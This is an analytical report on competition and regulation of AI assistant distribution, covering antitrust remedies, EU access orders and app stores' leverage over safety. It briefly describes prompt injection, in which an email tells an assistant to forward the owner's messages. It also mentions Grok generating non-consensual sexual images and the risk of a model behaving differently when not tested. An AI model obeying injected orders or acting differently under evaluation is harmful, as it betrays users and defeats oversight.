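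The states filed their own brief and returned to the subject in October, arguing that without a ban on paying for defaults, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). This argument doesn't fully answer Mehta's worry that, on the first day of a ban, Google would keep most of its defaults without paying for them.

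Outside groups have supported the plaintiffs. In *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asks the appeals court to instruct Mehta to prohibit payment for defaults. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* criticizes his reliance on AI. Once a court has found a violation, it should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favor, and the group argues that a "hope" about AI competition is such a doubt. Mehta cited that rule in December when he chose between the two sides' wording. But he also held that every remedy needs evidence, and he had evidence that a ban could hurt other companies. The appeals court may have to decide which principle governs when a remedy would help competition but might harm third parties.

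A ban might not settle whether Google can pay for Gemini's placement. The federal brief concerns "search-related payments", and it is debatable whether that includes payments for an assistant that also answers search questions.

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeals as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have announced a date. It ruled four months after the argument in the Microsoft case, so a decision before the spring of 2027 is unlikely.

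Google and the enforcers are still arguing before Mehta over how to carry out the judgment. The latest public step seems to be a late October filing in which Google told him that the enforcers were demanding more than he had ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### The suit over ChatGPT in Siri

Mehta's rules don't bind OpenAI or Apple when they deal with each other. A developer that thinks their contract has shut it out has to prove a separate antitrust violation, as X and xAI (now SpaceXAI) set out to do in a Texas federal court in August 2025.

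The plaintiffs' theory of harm resembles the one that succeeded against Google. Siri passed questions only to ChatGPT, so OpenAI received prompts it could learn from and rivals such as Grok did not. The plaintiffs also alleged that Apple took part because it feared "super apps", single apps that do so many things that people care less about which phone they own. Microsoft had feared Netscape's browser for much the same reason.

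Apple and OpenAI answered that the deal was never exclusive and asked the judge to dismiss the case. He refused in 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the refusal didn't mean he thought the deal was exclusive.

The absence of an exclusivity clause helps the defense but doesn't settle the question. Mehta treated Google's Play Store license as exclusive in practice, though it had no such clause either. SpaceXAI can likewise point out that ChatGPT was the only outside assistant in Siri for nearly two years. But Google made phone makers take its search box to get an app store they couldn't do without, and OpenAI had no comparable leverage over Apple. American law generally lets a company choose its partners, so Apple's decision to start with one isn't illegal in itself.

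SpaceXAI also has to show that the contract closed off a large part of the market. American courts usually look for at least 40 or 50 percent, and Google's contracts covered about half of all US searches. Based on the figures behind the complaint's 55 percent estimate, Siri would have to send ChatGPT about 72 percent of all its requests, including alarms and timers, for the contract to cover 40 percent of the chatbot market. If Siri sent 5 percent, the contract would cover about 3 percent. OpenAI hasn't published the share of requests Siri sends, but its statement that the integration flopped suggests that the share is low.

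SpaceXAI's best reply is the rule from the Microsoft case that protects young rivals before their losses can be measured. But in that case the government showed that Microsoft's contracts covered the main ways of getting a browser, whereas iPhone owners could always download Grok.

In September 2026 X and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple, which leaves them with an awkward case against OpenAI. Apple decided which assistants could work inside Siri, so they now have to show that its agreement with OpenAI kept Grok out and that Apple didn't simply prefer to wait. The suit is also less likely to open Siri to other assistants, since the judge would have to do that through an order against OpenAI. OpenAI could still owe large damages, because a company that wins an antitrust claim can collect three times its losses, and one party to an illegal agreement can owe the whole amount.

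On September 23 OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. He can do so only if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter, so SpaceXAI needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find both exclusivity and harm. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

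## What must platforms do to let rival assistants in?

A duty to give access requires the owner of an operating system or messaging app to let rival assistants use it. Unlike limits on contracts, this duty covers a firm that places its own assistant in its own product, as Google does on Pixel phones and Meta does in WhatsApp.

A duty to let rival assistants in is harder to write than a ban on certain contract terms. The regulator has to decide which functions the platform owner must open, what it may charge, and when it may turn a rival away. Most of the conflict at WhatsApp has been over price, while the main dispute on Android is over security.

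### How the Digital Markets Act reaches assistants

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's law for "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and consumers. It lists ten kinds of service, including virtual assistants, but its duties apply only to products the European Commission designates. As of September 2026, the Commission had never designated an assistant, Constantin reported. European commercial broadcasters had asked it in March to designate several, including Siri. In its first review of the law, published on April 28, the Commission found the DMA well suited to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it.

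Europeans therefore get no menu of assistants. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to offer one when someone first uses its assistant, but only if the Commission has designated that assistant. People who set up a new Android phone in the EU choose a browser and a search engine, while the phone maker chooses the assistant.

The Commission has instead worked through Android, which it designated in 2023. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires the owner of a designated operating system to give other firms free access to the features that its own services use. It also binds Apple, but the Commission's detailed iOS decision of March 2025 dealt with connected devices such as watches and headphones. The article doesn't cover Amazon's Echo speakers because the Commission hasn't designated their operating system.

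### What Google must open on Android

On July 16, 2026, after proceedings that began in January, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access as its own to 11 Android features. About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. They can make ChatGPT their default assistant, but they can't wake it by voice while the screen is off, as they can with Gemini, or have it order dinner through a delivery app while they do something else. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes each feature.

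| What an assistant needs | Android features Google must open | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to call it | Long press on the home button; wake word that works at any time | No |
| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context | Yes |
| Live input | Microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| The ability to act | Tasks inside other apps; operating an app's screen for the user; phone settings | Yes |
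| Computing resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | No |

Access must be free and work on every maker's Android phones. When Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals the same function at the same time. Google has until August 1, 2027, to comply, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a person could call ChatGPT with one phrase and Gemini with another.

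The Commission says explicitly that phone makers may still earn money by selling the default position under the decision. Google could still pay Samsung to have the side button on Galaxy phones in Europe open Gemini. But Google can't limit the 11 features to the default assistant, so a developer that loses the bidding could still offer an assistant that responds to a wake word and acts in other apps.

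Equal access would also let a rival assistant read the user's messages, provided the messaging app shares its data and the user consents. This would remove what may be the largest lasting obstacle to switching. Equal access would not help someone who never thinks of installing another assistant.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures "substantive and well-targeted". It argued they could curb Google's advantage and give firms more reason to innovate. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027 and did not include certification.

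A second decision on the same day covers the data Google collects from searches. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that, from January 2027, AI chatbots with search functions may receive this data in anonymized form at a price set by formula. Both decisions are binding, but the proceedings behind them can't lead to fines, so the Commission would have to open a separate case if Google didn't comply.

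### Google's security objection

Google's main objection is that outside apps would get deep permissions that bypass the phone's protections. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google warned of a security catastrophe.

Letting in rival assistants does carry a security risk. An assistant that reads the screen and acts in other apps may encounter text planted to give it orders, such as an email telling it to forward the owner's messages. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Gemini is exposed to it too, so the objection to letting rivals in depends on whether Google protects users better than they would, and on who should judge that.

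The Commission partly accepted Google's point. Users must consent before an assistant gets access to any feature, and EU privacy and security law still applies. For five of the 11 features, Google may also admit only assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent bodies will certify assistants and must decide within four weeks of each application. Google must publish its final terms by May 1, 2027, and may not add commercial conditions.

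Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that this gives much of the control back to Google. Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of serious harm, an undefined standard. Some conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are hard to check from outside.

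The analysis also finds the decision inconsistent with the iOS decision, in which the Commission said that a gatekeeper may not exclude firms merely because it doesn't trust them. It suggests that the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees an assistant that acts for the user as riskier than a smartwatch. That distinction is sensible, but it means a rival could have its own wake word and still be unable to book a taxi, because the restricted features are the ones that make an assistant more useful than a chat app. The list of restricted features is also odd because it leaves out live access to the microphone and camera, for which a rival needs only the same user consent as Google does.

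Critics of the decision also raised concerns about the cost of phones, because a wake word that works at any time needs a special chip. The Commission replied that the duty covers only phones that already have the hardware, and that Google can't pass the engineering work to phone makers. The Commission has published no estimate of what the work will cost Google.

Google appealed against both decisions in September, telling the EU's General Court that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also argues that Android is already open, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Owners can change the default setting, but Android is less open when it comes to the wake word. Perplexity got one on the Galaxy S26 through a deal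 with Samsung, and a developer without such a deal has no equivalent route. An appeal doesn't suspend the decisions unless the court orders it.

### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta provides. Until January 2026, people could also use WhatsApp to chat with assistants connected through that interface, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity or the smaller Luzia and Poke. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced new terms that barred general-purpose assistants from the interface starting January 15, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. Meta said that chatbots strained systems it hadn't designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

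The DMA was little help here. The Commission has designated WhatsApp, but the duty to open a messaging service covers only other messaging services. Authorities instead used ordinary competition law, which forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position, and interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues.

Italy acted first. The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating the prominence Meta gave Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and on December 24 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms (*A576*, 2025). Meta let chatbots stay in Italy but announced a charge of €0.0572 per reply from February 16. It said it would introduce such pricing where the law required it to admit chatbots (Neowin, *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*).

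In early March, while the Commission was preparing its own order, Meta extended paid access to the rest of Europe for 12 months. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* puts the price at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. A user who got ten answers a day would cost the developer about €15 to €40 a month. Few developers could afford that for users who pay nothing. In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer earned an average of $4.80 a year per new user, which would cover about 70 replies at the Italian rate.

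The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to iPhone in Canada's *The EU Just Forced Meta to Open WhatsApp to ChatGPT, Perplexity* (2026), but that didn't satisfy the Commission. On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before October 15, including free access. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that Meta appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging and to have abused that position. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

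Teresa Ribera (2026), who is in charge of EU competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the Commission had last imposed such measures in 2019. She argued that the market could tip toward one firm before the investigation ended. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. She added that Meta did not have to build anything new, because it only had to return to its earlier practice. The order therefore demands far less than the Android decision.

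Brazil went through the same sequence in a few months. The makers of Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, which suspended Meta's terms in January 2026. MLex's *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms* reported that a federal court blocked that order. The court later reinstated it, reasoning that Meta's ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order on March 4.

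Meta then charged for chatbots' messages in Brazil too, arguing that the order hadn't forbidden a fee and that the fee was reasonable. In April the tribunal disagreed and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) a day until Meta complied, CADE announced. The daily fine equals about ten seconds of Meta's revenue. The Commission can fine Meta up to 10 percent of its yearly revenue for disobeying the European order.

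Meta's argument about strain has not persuaded any of these authorities. CADE's tribunal held that shutting out every outside assistant was disproportionate to the problem. The Commission also rejected the argument, and Meta's claim that assistants don't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A fee would be a more proportionate response to heavy traffic than a ban, but the authorities objected to the level and effect of Meta's fee. Meta doesn't seem to have published how much it costs to carry a message.

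Meta's complaint about fairness has become stronger since June, when it said the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). But at the time, other businesses could also reply to customers for free, and replies are most of what an assistant sends. On October 1 Meta resumed charging all businesses for replies (Meta (2026)). As the European order stands, AI firms should still get them free, so they now have an advantage over a shop or an airline that answers its customers on WhatsApp.

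A moderate fee might therefore be a better permanent rule. Poke's developer, one of the companies that complained to the Commission, said it was open to "reasonable" charges and would prefer to pay per user (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). A per-user fee wouldn't rise with how much each person used the assistant. But someone would have to decide what fee is reasonable, and the Commission avoided that question by restoring free access.

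### The United Kingdom and Japan

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a firm "strategic market status" and then write rules for that firm. In October 2025 the CMA gave Apple and Google this status for their mobile platforms (operating systems, app stores and browsers). It also gave Google the status in search. The search decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves out the Gemini app, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

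Strategic market status does not by itself require a firm to admit rivals. In February 2026 the CMA proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on app stores and access to iOS. Apple's included a process for developers, including those who make assistants, to request access to iPhone features, but Apple could refuse. This process is much weaker than the EU's Android decision, which names the features and sets dates.

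Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect on December 18, 2025, has already changed one way users reach assistants. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and Japan's Fair Trade Commission applies it to Apple and Google. The law doesn't list assistants, but it requires the owner of an operating system to let other apps use the system's functions as well as the owner's apps do, and to make defaults easy to change.

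As the law took effect, Apple let iPhone owners use the side button to open another company's voice assistant instead of Siri, but only in Japan. The button opens the app without giving it Siri's access to messages or photos. The change therefore makes rival assistants easier to open but doesn't give them most of the abilities that the Android decision would.

Apple warned that the Japanese law would create new openings for malware and scams. The law lets a firm restrict access to protect security, privacy or children if no less restrictive measure would give the same protection. Japan thus initially left the details to Apple and Google, whereas the EU specified them for Android.

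### Have the rules changed which assistants people use?

There is almost no evidence yet that access rules have changed which assistants people use. Google doesn't have to open Android's features to rivals until August 2027. Neither Apple nor the Japanese authority appears to have published how many people have reassigned the iPhone's side button. The best measurements of any access rule come from Europe's browser menus, which raised Firefox's use on iPhones, but results for browsers are weak evidence about assistants.

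ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe after the June order, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*, though Notebookcheck found that it was reaching users gradually. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users came back.

Usage before the ban suggests that the effect on ChatGPT will be small. In late 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used it on WhatsApp. Even if all 50 million had used it every week, they would have been about 6 percent of the total. ChatGPT also kept growing during the five months when Meta shut it out or charged for access, so Meta has a fair point that OpenAI doesn't need WhatsApp.

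The point is much weaker for a small assistant such as Luzia, which built its audience inside messaging apps and can't count on people to seek out its own app. If the orders change what people use, the change should show up first among small firms like this. Their gains would be important to them but hardly visible in market shares.

Access rules can also delay a product. To the extent that the DMA caused Apple to hold Siri AI back from European iPhones, its clearest effect on assistants by the fall of 2026 was to leave iPhone owners in the EU with one fewer option.

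## Does control of distribution give a few firms leverage over AI safety standards?

A distributor has leverage over safety standards if a developer changes its assistant, or the way it handles people's data, because the distributor insists. Apple has used this leverage over images and privacy, and both big app stores set rules meant to protect children. No distributor is known to have changed how a developer trains its models.

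A distributor needs four things to have leverage:

- It can refuse the assistant or remove it later.
- It can observe how the assistant behaves.
- It gains more than it loses by insisting.
- It controls a route to users that the developer can't easily replace with a website, an app or a device of its own.

A phone maker that can remove an assistant but can't see what it tells people will act only when somebody complains. An app store that sees every fault but earns a commission on subscriptions may prefer to wait. A developer can ignore both the phone maker and the store if its users would follow it to its website.

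A placement contract would be the natural place for a safety condition, because the distributor could make default placement depend on it. No safety condition in a default placement contract for an AI assistant appears to be public. The testimony about Google's deal with Samsung covered payments and duration. Apple has published privacy terms for ChatGPT in Siri, but not the contract. The unpublished terms may well include safety conditions, since a phone maker would want to be able to end the deal if its default assistant did something disgraceful. For now, the evidence on distributors' leverage over safety standards comes mostly from app stores and from Apple's dealings with its suppliers.

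### What the app stores did about Grok

In early January 2026, people on the social network X found that Grok would edit photos to undress women, and sometimes children, on request. X limited image generation for non-paying users but left it open to subscribers, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until Elon Musk dealt with the problem.

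The senators pointed out that both stores already banned such images. In their letter, quoted in Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they added that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims that app stores are safer than direct downloads. The argument was well chosen because Apple and Google defend their control over what people install, and their commissions, partly on safety grounds.

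Neither company removed the apps, but Apple had already acted in private. It described its actions in a January 30 letter to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple decided that both apps broke its rules and asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected the first update as too weak. In the next round it accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's, warning that it might remove the app. It approved Grok only after further changes.

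In January xAI, Grok's developer, restricted image editing to subscribers, limited how users could edit photos of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. Apple's threat probably contributed, but governments were also putting pressure on xAI at the time. Within a week of the senators' letter, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations. xAI's country-specific blocks look like a response to governments, because Apple's rules gave xAI no reason to treat countries differently.

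The condition was only partly effective. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, NBC News documented dozens of new sexualized images of people who hadn't consented, all from the month before NBC published Apple's letter. There were far fewer than in January, but some users got around the limits by asking for images of people in towels or skintight costumes.

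Apple's only strong tool was the threat to remove Grok from the App Store. Rejecting an update leaves the old version on people's phones. Grok also makes its images on xAI's servers, so xAI can change what the model will draw without sending Apple anything to review. This also made the problem hard for Apple to observe. Apple contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, so it learned about the images when the public did.

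It's less clear that Apple gained by insisting. It protected its reputation and its argument about safe app stores, but it also earns a commission on Grok subscriptions sold through the App Store, and it was in a lawsuit with xAI. In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of promoting ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store, calling it an "unequivocal antitrust violation" (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*). If Apple had removed Grok five months later, xAI could have told the court that Apple had excluded a competitor of its partner, OpenAI. Nothing public shows whether this influenced Apple.

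People could also still have reached Grok if Apple had removed its app. Testers for Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, used the assistant through its phone app, its website and an account on X for the review *Grok and @grok on X*. iPhone owners can open the website in Safari. But xAI evidently thought the app was worth keeping in the store, because it made the changes Apple wanted.

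Google doesn't appear to have said what it did about Grok. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2026) bans sexual deepfakes made without consent and apps that claim to undress people. Sherman, who campaigns on this issue for the feminist advocacy group UltraViolet Action, writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) that Grok was still in both companies' app stores in December 2026. She adds that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had just sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, over its handling of sexualized images.

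### Hundreds of smaller apps

Musk is an unusually hard developer to discipline. Apple and Google should have found it easier to control "nudify" apps, simple tools that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. These apps aren't assistants, but the same stores review them, and most of their makers depend far more on a store than xAI does.

*Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 "nudify" apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The group later used new accounts to search both stores for seven terms, such as "nudify" and "undress". About 40 percent of the apps that came up could show women nude or scantily clad, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*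 also reported that both companies had run ads for such apps in search results, and that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors.

San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters concerning 13 apps in July (Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple removed several of the apps within days (Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

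On October 16, Apple tightened its App Store rules to name sexual images made without consent, including AI images, as content that developers must keep off their apps. It also added a rule on apps that behave one way during review and another after approval. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, notes that Apple presented both as things it had long prohibited. About two weeks later, Wired described a network of more than 400 apps that could produce sexual deepfakes. Apple removed 19 that had hidden such tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

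Commissions are a poor explanation for this record. The apps in the January report had earned $117 million. Stores take at most 30 percent, so the two companies shared at most about $35 million, which is less than Apple's revenue in an hour. Sherman's figure is $3.9 billion, but she counts Grok as a nudify app, and most people who pay for a general assistant presumably want it for other things.

Poor monitoring explains more. The three senators wrote to the companies again in November, describing how some developers add the forbidden feature after Apple or Google has approved the app. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) questions whether the stores can recognize repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval. But a small watchdog found some apps by typing "nudify" into a search box. The stores could have looked for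 those and apparently didn't, perhaps because nobody was pressing them to.

App stores do get developers to meet their conditions when a reviewer can see the fault. Apple (2021) told the US Senate that it reviewed more than 100,000 submissions a week and rejected about 40 percent, mostly for bugs and crashes. About 80 percent of the rejected apps were fixed and then accepted, so Apple's review led to improvements in roughly 32,000 submissions a week. A chatbot's bad behavior is harder to reproduce than a crash, because the chatbot may behave well for the reviewer and badly for the next user.

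### Privacy terms for ChatGPT and Gemini in Siri

When Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2024, it included privacy protections for people who use ChatGPT through Siri without an account. Apple hides their IP addresses, and OpenAI agreed not to store their requests or train its models on them. For people who connect their own ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI's usual policies apply instead.

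Apple had the power to refuse, because nobody gets into Siri without its consent. It also gained by insisting on privacy protections, since it sells its phones partly on privacy and requests that OpenAI can't learn from don't improve a competitor to Siri. Apple can enforce only one of the two main protections itself. It hides users' IP addresses, because requests reach OpenAI through Apple, but it can't see whether OpenAI deletes the requests afterwards and has to rely on OpenAI's promise.

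The terms cover very little ChatGPT use, because most people use OpenAI's own app and website, where OpenAI may train on free users' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI accepted strict terms for a route that it says hardly anyone used. The terms are therefore evidence that a distributor can protect people who reach an assistant through it, but not that it can change a developer's general practice.

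Apple has more control over the models based on Gemini because it runs them itself, so it doesn't have to rely on a promise from Google to delete people's questions. Apple has also published software from its AI servers so that outside researchers can check how they handle data. Apple obtained this privacy condition as a paying customer, and Google probably gave up little by forgoing the questions people ask Siri, since it already learns from billions of searches.

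Because Apple runs these models, it also decides which requests they refuse. Buying the model gave Apple more control over an assistant's behavior than any app store has. But Apple has not said publicly that it asked Google or OpenAI for safety tests, or for any say in how they train their models.

### Apple's own news summaries

In late 2024 Apple introduced an AI feature that summarized iPhone notifications. That December the BBC complained that a summary under its name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Other summaries contained false claims that a darts player had won a final he hadn't yet played and that Israel's prime minister had been arrested.

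Apple first said it would label the summaries more clearly. On January 16, 2025, it switched them off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and the public update followed on January 27, about six weeks after the BBC's complaint. The summaries later returned with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

Apple had full control in this case because the feature was its own, ran on its own phones and had no other route to users. It still took six weeks to act, and it did so after publishers and press-freedom groups had complained in public. When a distributor also has to negotiate with an outside developer, that developer's critics may not be able to expect a response much faster than six weeks.

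The BBC's reputation was at stake, but it could only ask for changes. A distributor can discipline a separate developer, but that check is missing when the distributor supplies its own assistant. For Siri AI, Meta AI in WhatsApp or Gemini on a Pixel phone, any outside pressure has to come from users, publishers, courts or regulators.

### Age limits and personal data

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require apps that offer chatbots to filter objectionable material, let people report it and keep underage users away from anything above the app's age rating. The age check may use "verified or declared age", so a developer can comply by asking children how old they are. Developers also answer the questions that determine their own apps' ratings. Grok is rated 13+ in Apple's store and Teen in Google's. In July 2026 Google required only gambling and dating apps to block minors outright.

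App stores are well placed to do more, since many parents enter their child's age on the account when they set up the child's phone. So far, though, AI companies have made the larger changes. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after parents sued it and lawmakers took up the issue. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

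Apple's rule about personal data has more force. It requires apps to disclose clearly when they will share someone's data with another company's AI and to get explicit permission first. Apple made this change in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). Google also applies its disclosure and consent requirements to apps that build in another firm's AI.

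Apple enforces its version of the rule. On the Apple Developer Forums, one developer quoted a rejection notice telling them to explain what data the app sends, name the recipient and ask permission. In another thread, *iOS App Review*, a developer who couldn't satisfy the reviewer feared that their company would go bankrupt. People post on such forums when they have grievances, so the posts can't show how often this happens. They do show that the rule works on small firms because the reviewer can see that the consent screen is missing and the developer has no other store to turn to.

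The rule applies to a diet app that passes its users' messages to OpenAI. It restricts the ChatGPT app much less, because that app's users give their data to OpenAI directly. Apple can require OpenAI to publish a privacy policy and ask for consent, but the rule doesn't limit what OpenAI learns from users' conversations once they agree.

Apple's control over iPhone apps also depends on the country. In the European Union and Japan, people can install apps from other stores, where Apple applies only some of its guidelines. Its privacy and age rules still apply, but most of its rules about offensive content don't. In October Apple added that it would also block these stores from offering apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children. A developer whose assistant Apple found merely offensive could still reach iPhone owners there.

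### Which harms a distributor can reach

| Harm | Can the distributor see it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| An app sends personal data to an AI firm without asking | Usually, by testing the app | Refuse the app |
| An assistant makes sexual images of real people | Partly, from its own tests and from complaints | Threaten removal |
| A child uses an assistant meant for adults | Partly, if the phone's account includes an age | Block the download or tell the app the user's age group |
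| A developer trains a model in a way that makes it unsafe | No | Ask questions, or choose another supplier |
| A laboratory misuses or loses control of a model it hasn't released | No | Almost nothing |

An assistant's app mostly provides access to a model that runs in the developer's data center. By the time an app store reviewer sees the app, the developer has already chosen the training data, trained the model and decided which tests to run. The reviewer can type questions into the assistant and may find that it gives a child dangerous advice, but this won't show whether the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

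Model supply offers a better opportunity to influence safety standards, because a buyer such as Apple can demand test results before it signs and go elsewhere if it doesn't like them. Apple reportedly compared models before it chose Google's, but nobody has said whether safety was part of the comparison. A buyer also has no natural reason to ask about models in the supplier's laboratory that it isn't buying.

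Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them. Some harms, such as theft of the model or an experiment that goes wrong, can occur at that stage, before the model reaches any consumer. Apple could in theory refuse to carry ChatGPT until OpenAI opened its laboratory to inspectors. But it would then be withholding the most popular assistant from its customers while offering them Siri AI, which would annoy them and draw the attention of competition authorities. No distributor is known to have tried anything similar.

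### The case for having few distributors

When one company controls an access point, a single decision can protect everyone who uses it. Apple's consent rule for third-party AI covers every app in its store, including those whose developers would not have thought to ask for consent. When Apple switched off its faulty news summaries, they disappeared from every iPhone that installed the update, and publishers did not have to persuade any other company.

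The cases support this argument for faults that are easy to see and define. The support is weaker for nudify apps. For years, Apple and Google had a rule against these apps and the power to enforce it, but still let them through. One decision protects many people only if the company keeps checking that developers obey it, and those checks are a recurring expense.

The other advantage is that governments have few firms to deal with. San Francisco's city attorney reached the makers of 13 apps by writing to two companies, and some apps were gone within days. Finding the developers, several of them perhaps abroad, would have taken much longer. Utah took the same approach with a 2025 law that requires app stores to verify users' ages and tell developers which age group each person is in.

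Sherman's group wants state attorneys general to go further and pursue the stores themselves. She cites the $17 billion settlement that attorneys general reached with Meta in August 2026 as a sign of how much pressure they can apply. This is the better of the two arguments for concentration, because the record shows that Apple and Google removed apps after almost every official or press inquiry. It assumes, though, that outside inquiries continue, because the stores can remove apps but need government pressure to motivate them.

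Governments can also pressure app stores for worse ends. In their January letter, the senators contrasted the delay over Grok with how quickly the stores had removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement. Apple and Google had removed those apps under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. With only two firms to persuade, officials can get an assistant removed from most phones because it is harmful or simply because they dislike what it says.

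### The case against

A fault in a shared model can affect several assistants at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault each year and that two phone brands each have half the users. If the brands use separate models that fail independently, there is about a 2 percent chance that a fault affects at least one brand and a 1 in 10,000 chance that faults affect both. If they share a model, there is a 1 percent chance that a fault affects both. The average number of people harmed is the same, but when a shared model fails, nobody has an unaffected phone to compare with or switch to.

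The main assistants on iPhones and Galaxy phones now both use Gemini technology, so it is reasonable to worry that one fault could affect both. No fault is known to have spread this way. Apple trains and runs its own version, which may remove some of Google's faults and add others. A shared model can be repaired faster if the supplier can fix it for everyone, but Apple has to update its own version.

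Payment for placement can also outweigh safety, because a distributor that removes an assistant loses the money. Competition among developers reduces this loss, making it cheaper for the distributor to insist on safety. In the earlier hypothetical auction, a phone maker that found the incumbent's assistant dangerous could switch to the rival and lose little, provided the rival still offered its highest price. If no rival could bid, the phone maker would lose the incumbent's whole payment.

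None of the cases is an example of a distributor keeping an unsafe assistant for a placement payment. No safety dispute over Google's payments to Samsung has become public. Apple's cut of Grok subscriptions may have mattered more, but nobody outside the companies knows its size.

Weak competition may also reduce the pressure for quality, including safety. Google's study of worse search results suggested that a dominant firm can let quality slip. People can leave an assistant more easily than a search engine, as some left ChatGPT in early 2026, but leaving helps only when the users themselves are harmed. Grok's images harmed the people in the photos, while the users who requested them got what they wanted. More competition among assistants wouldn't have protected those people, and could have rewarded the least scrupulous developer.

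Safety can also serve as a pretext for keeping out rivals. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over its rules for apps that track people across other companies' services. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's consent rule for third-party AI could raise a similar question, because apps that use a rival's model must show users an extra screen. Apple can argue that data sent to another company is at greater risk than data that stays on its own servers.

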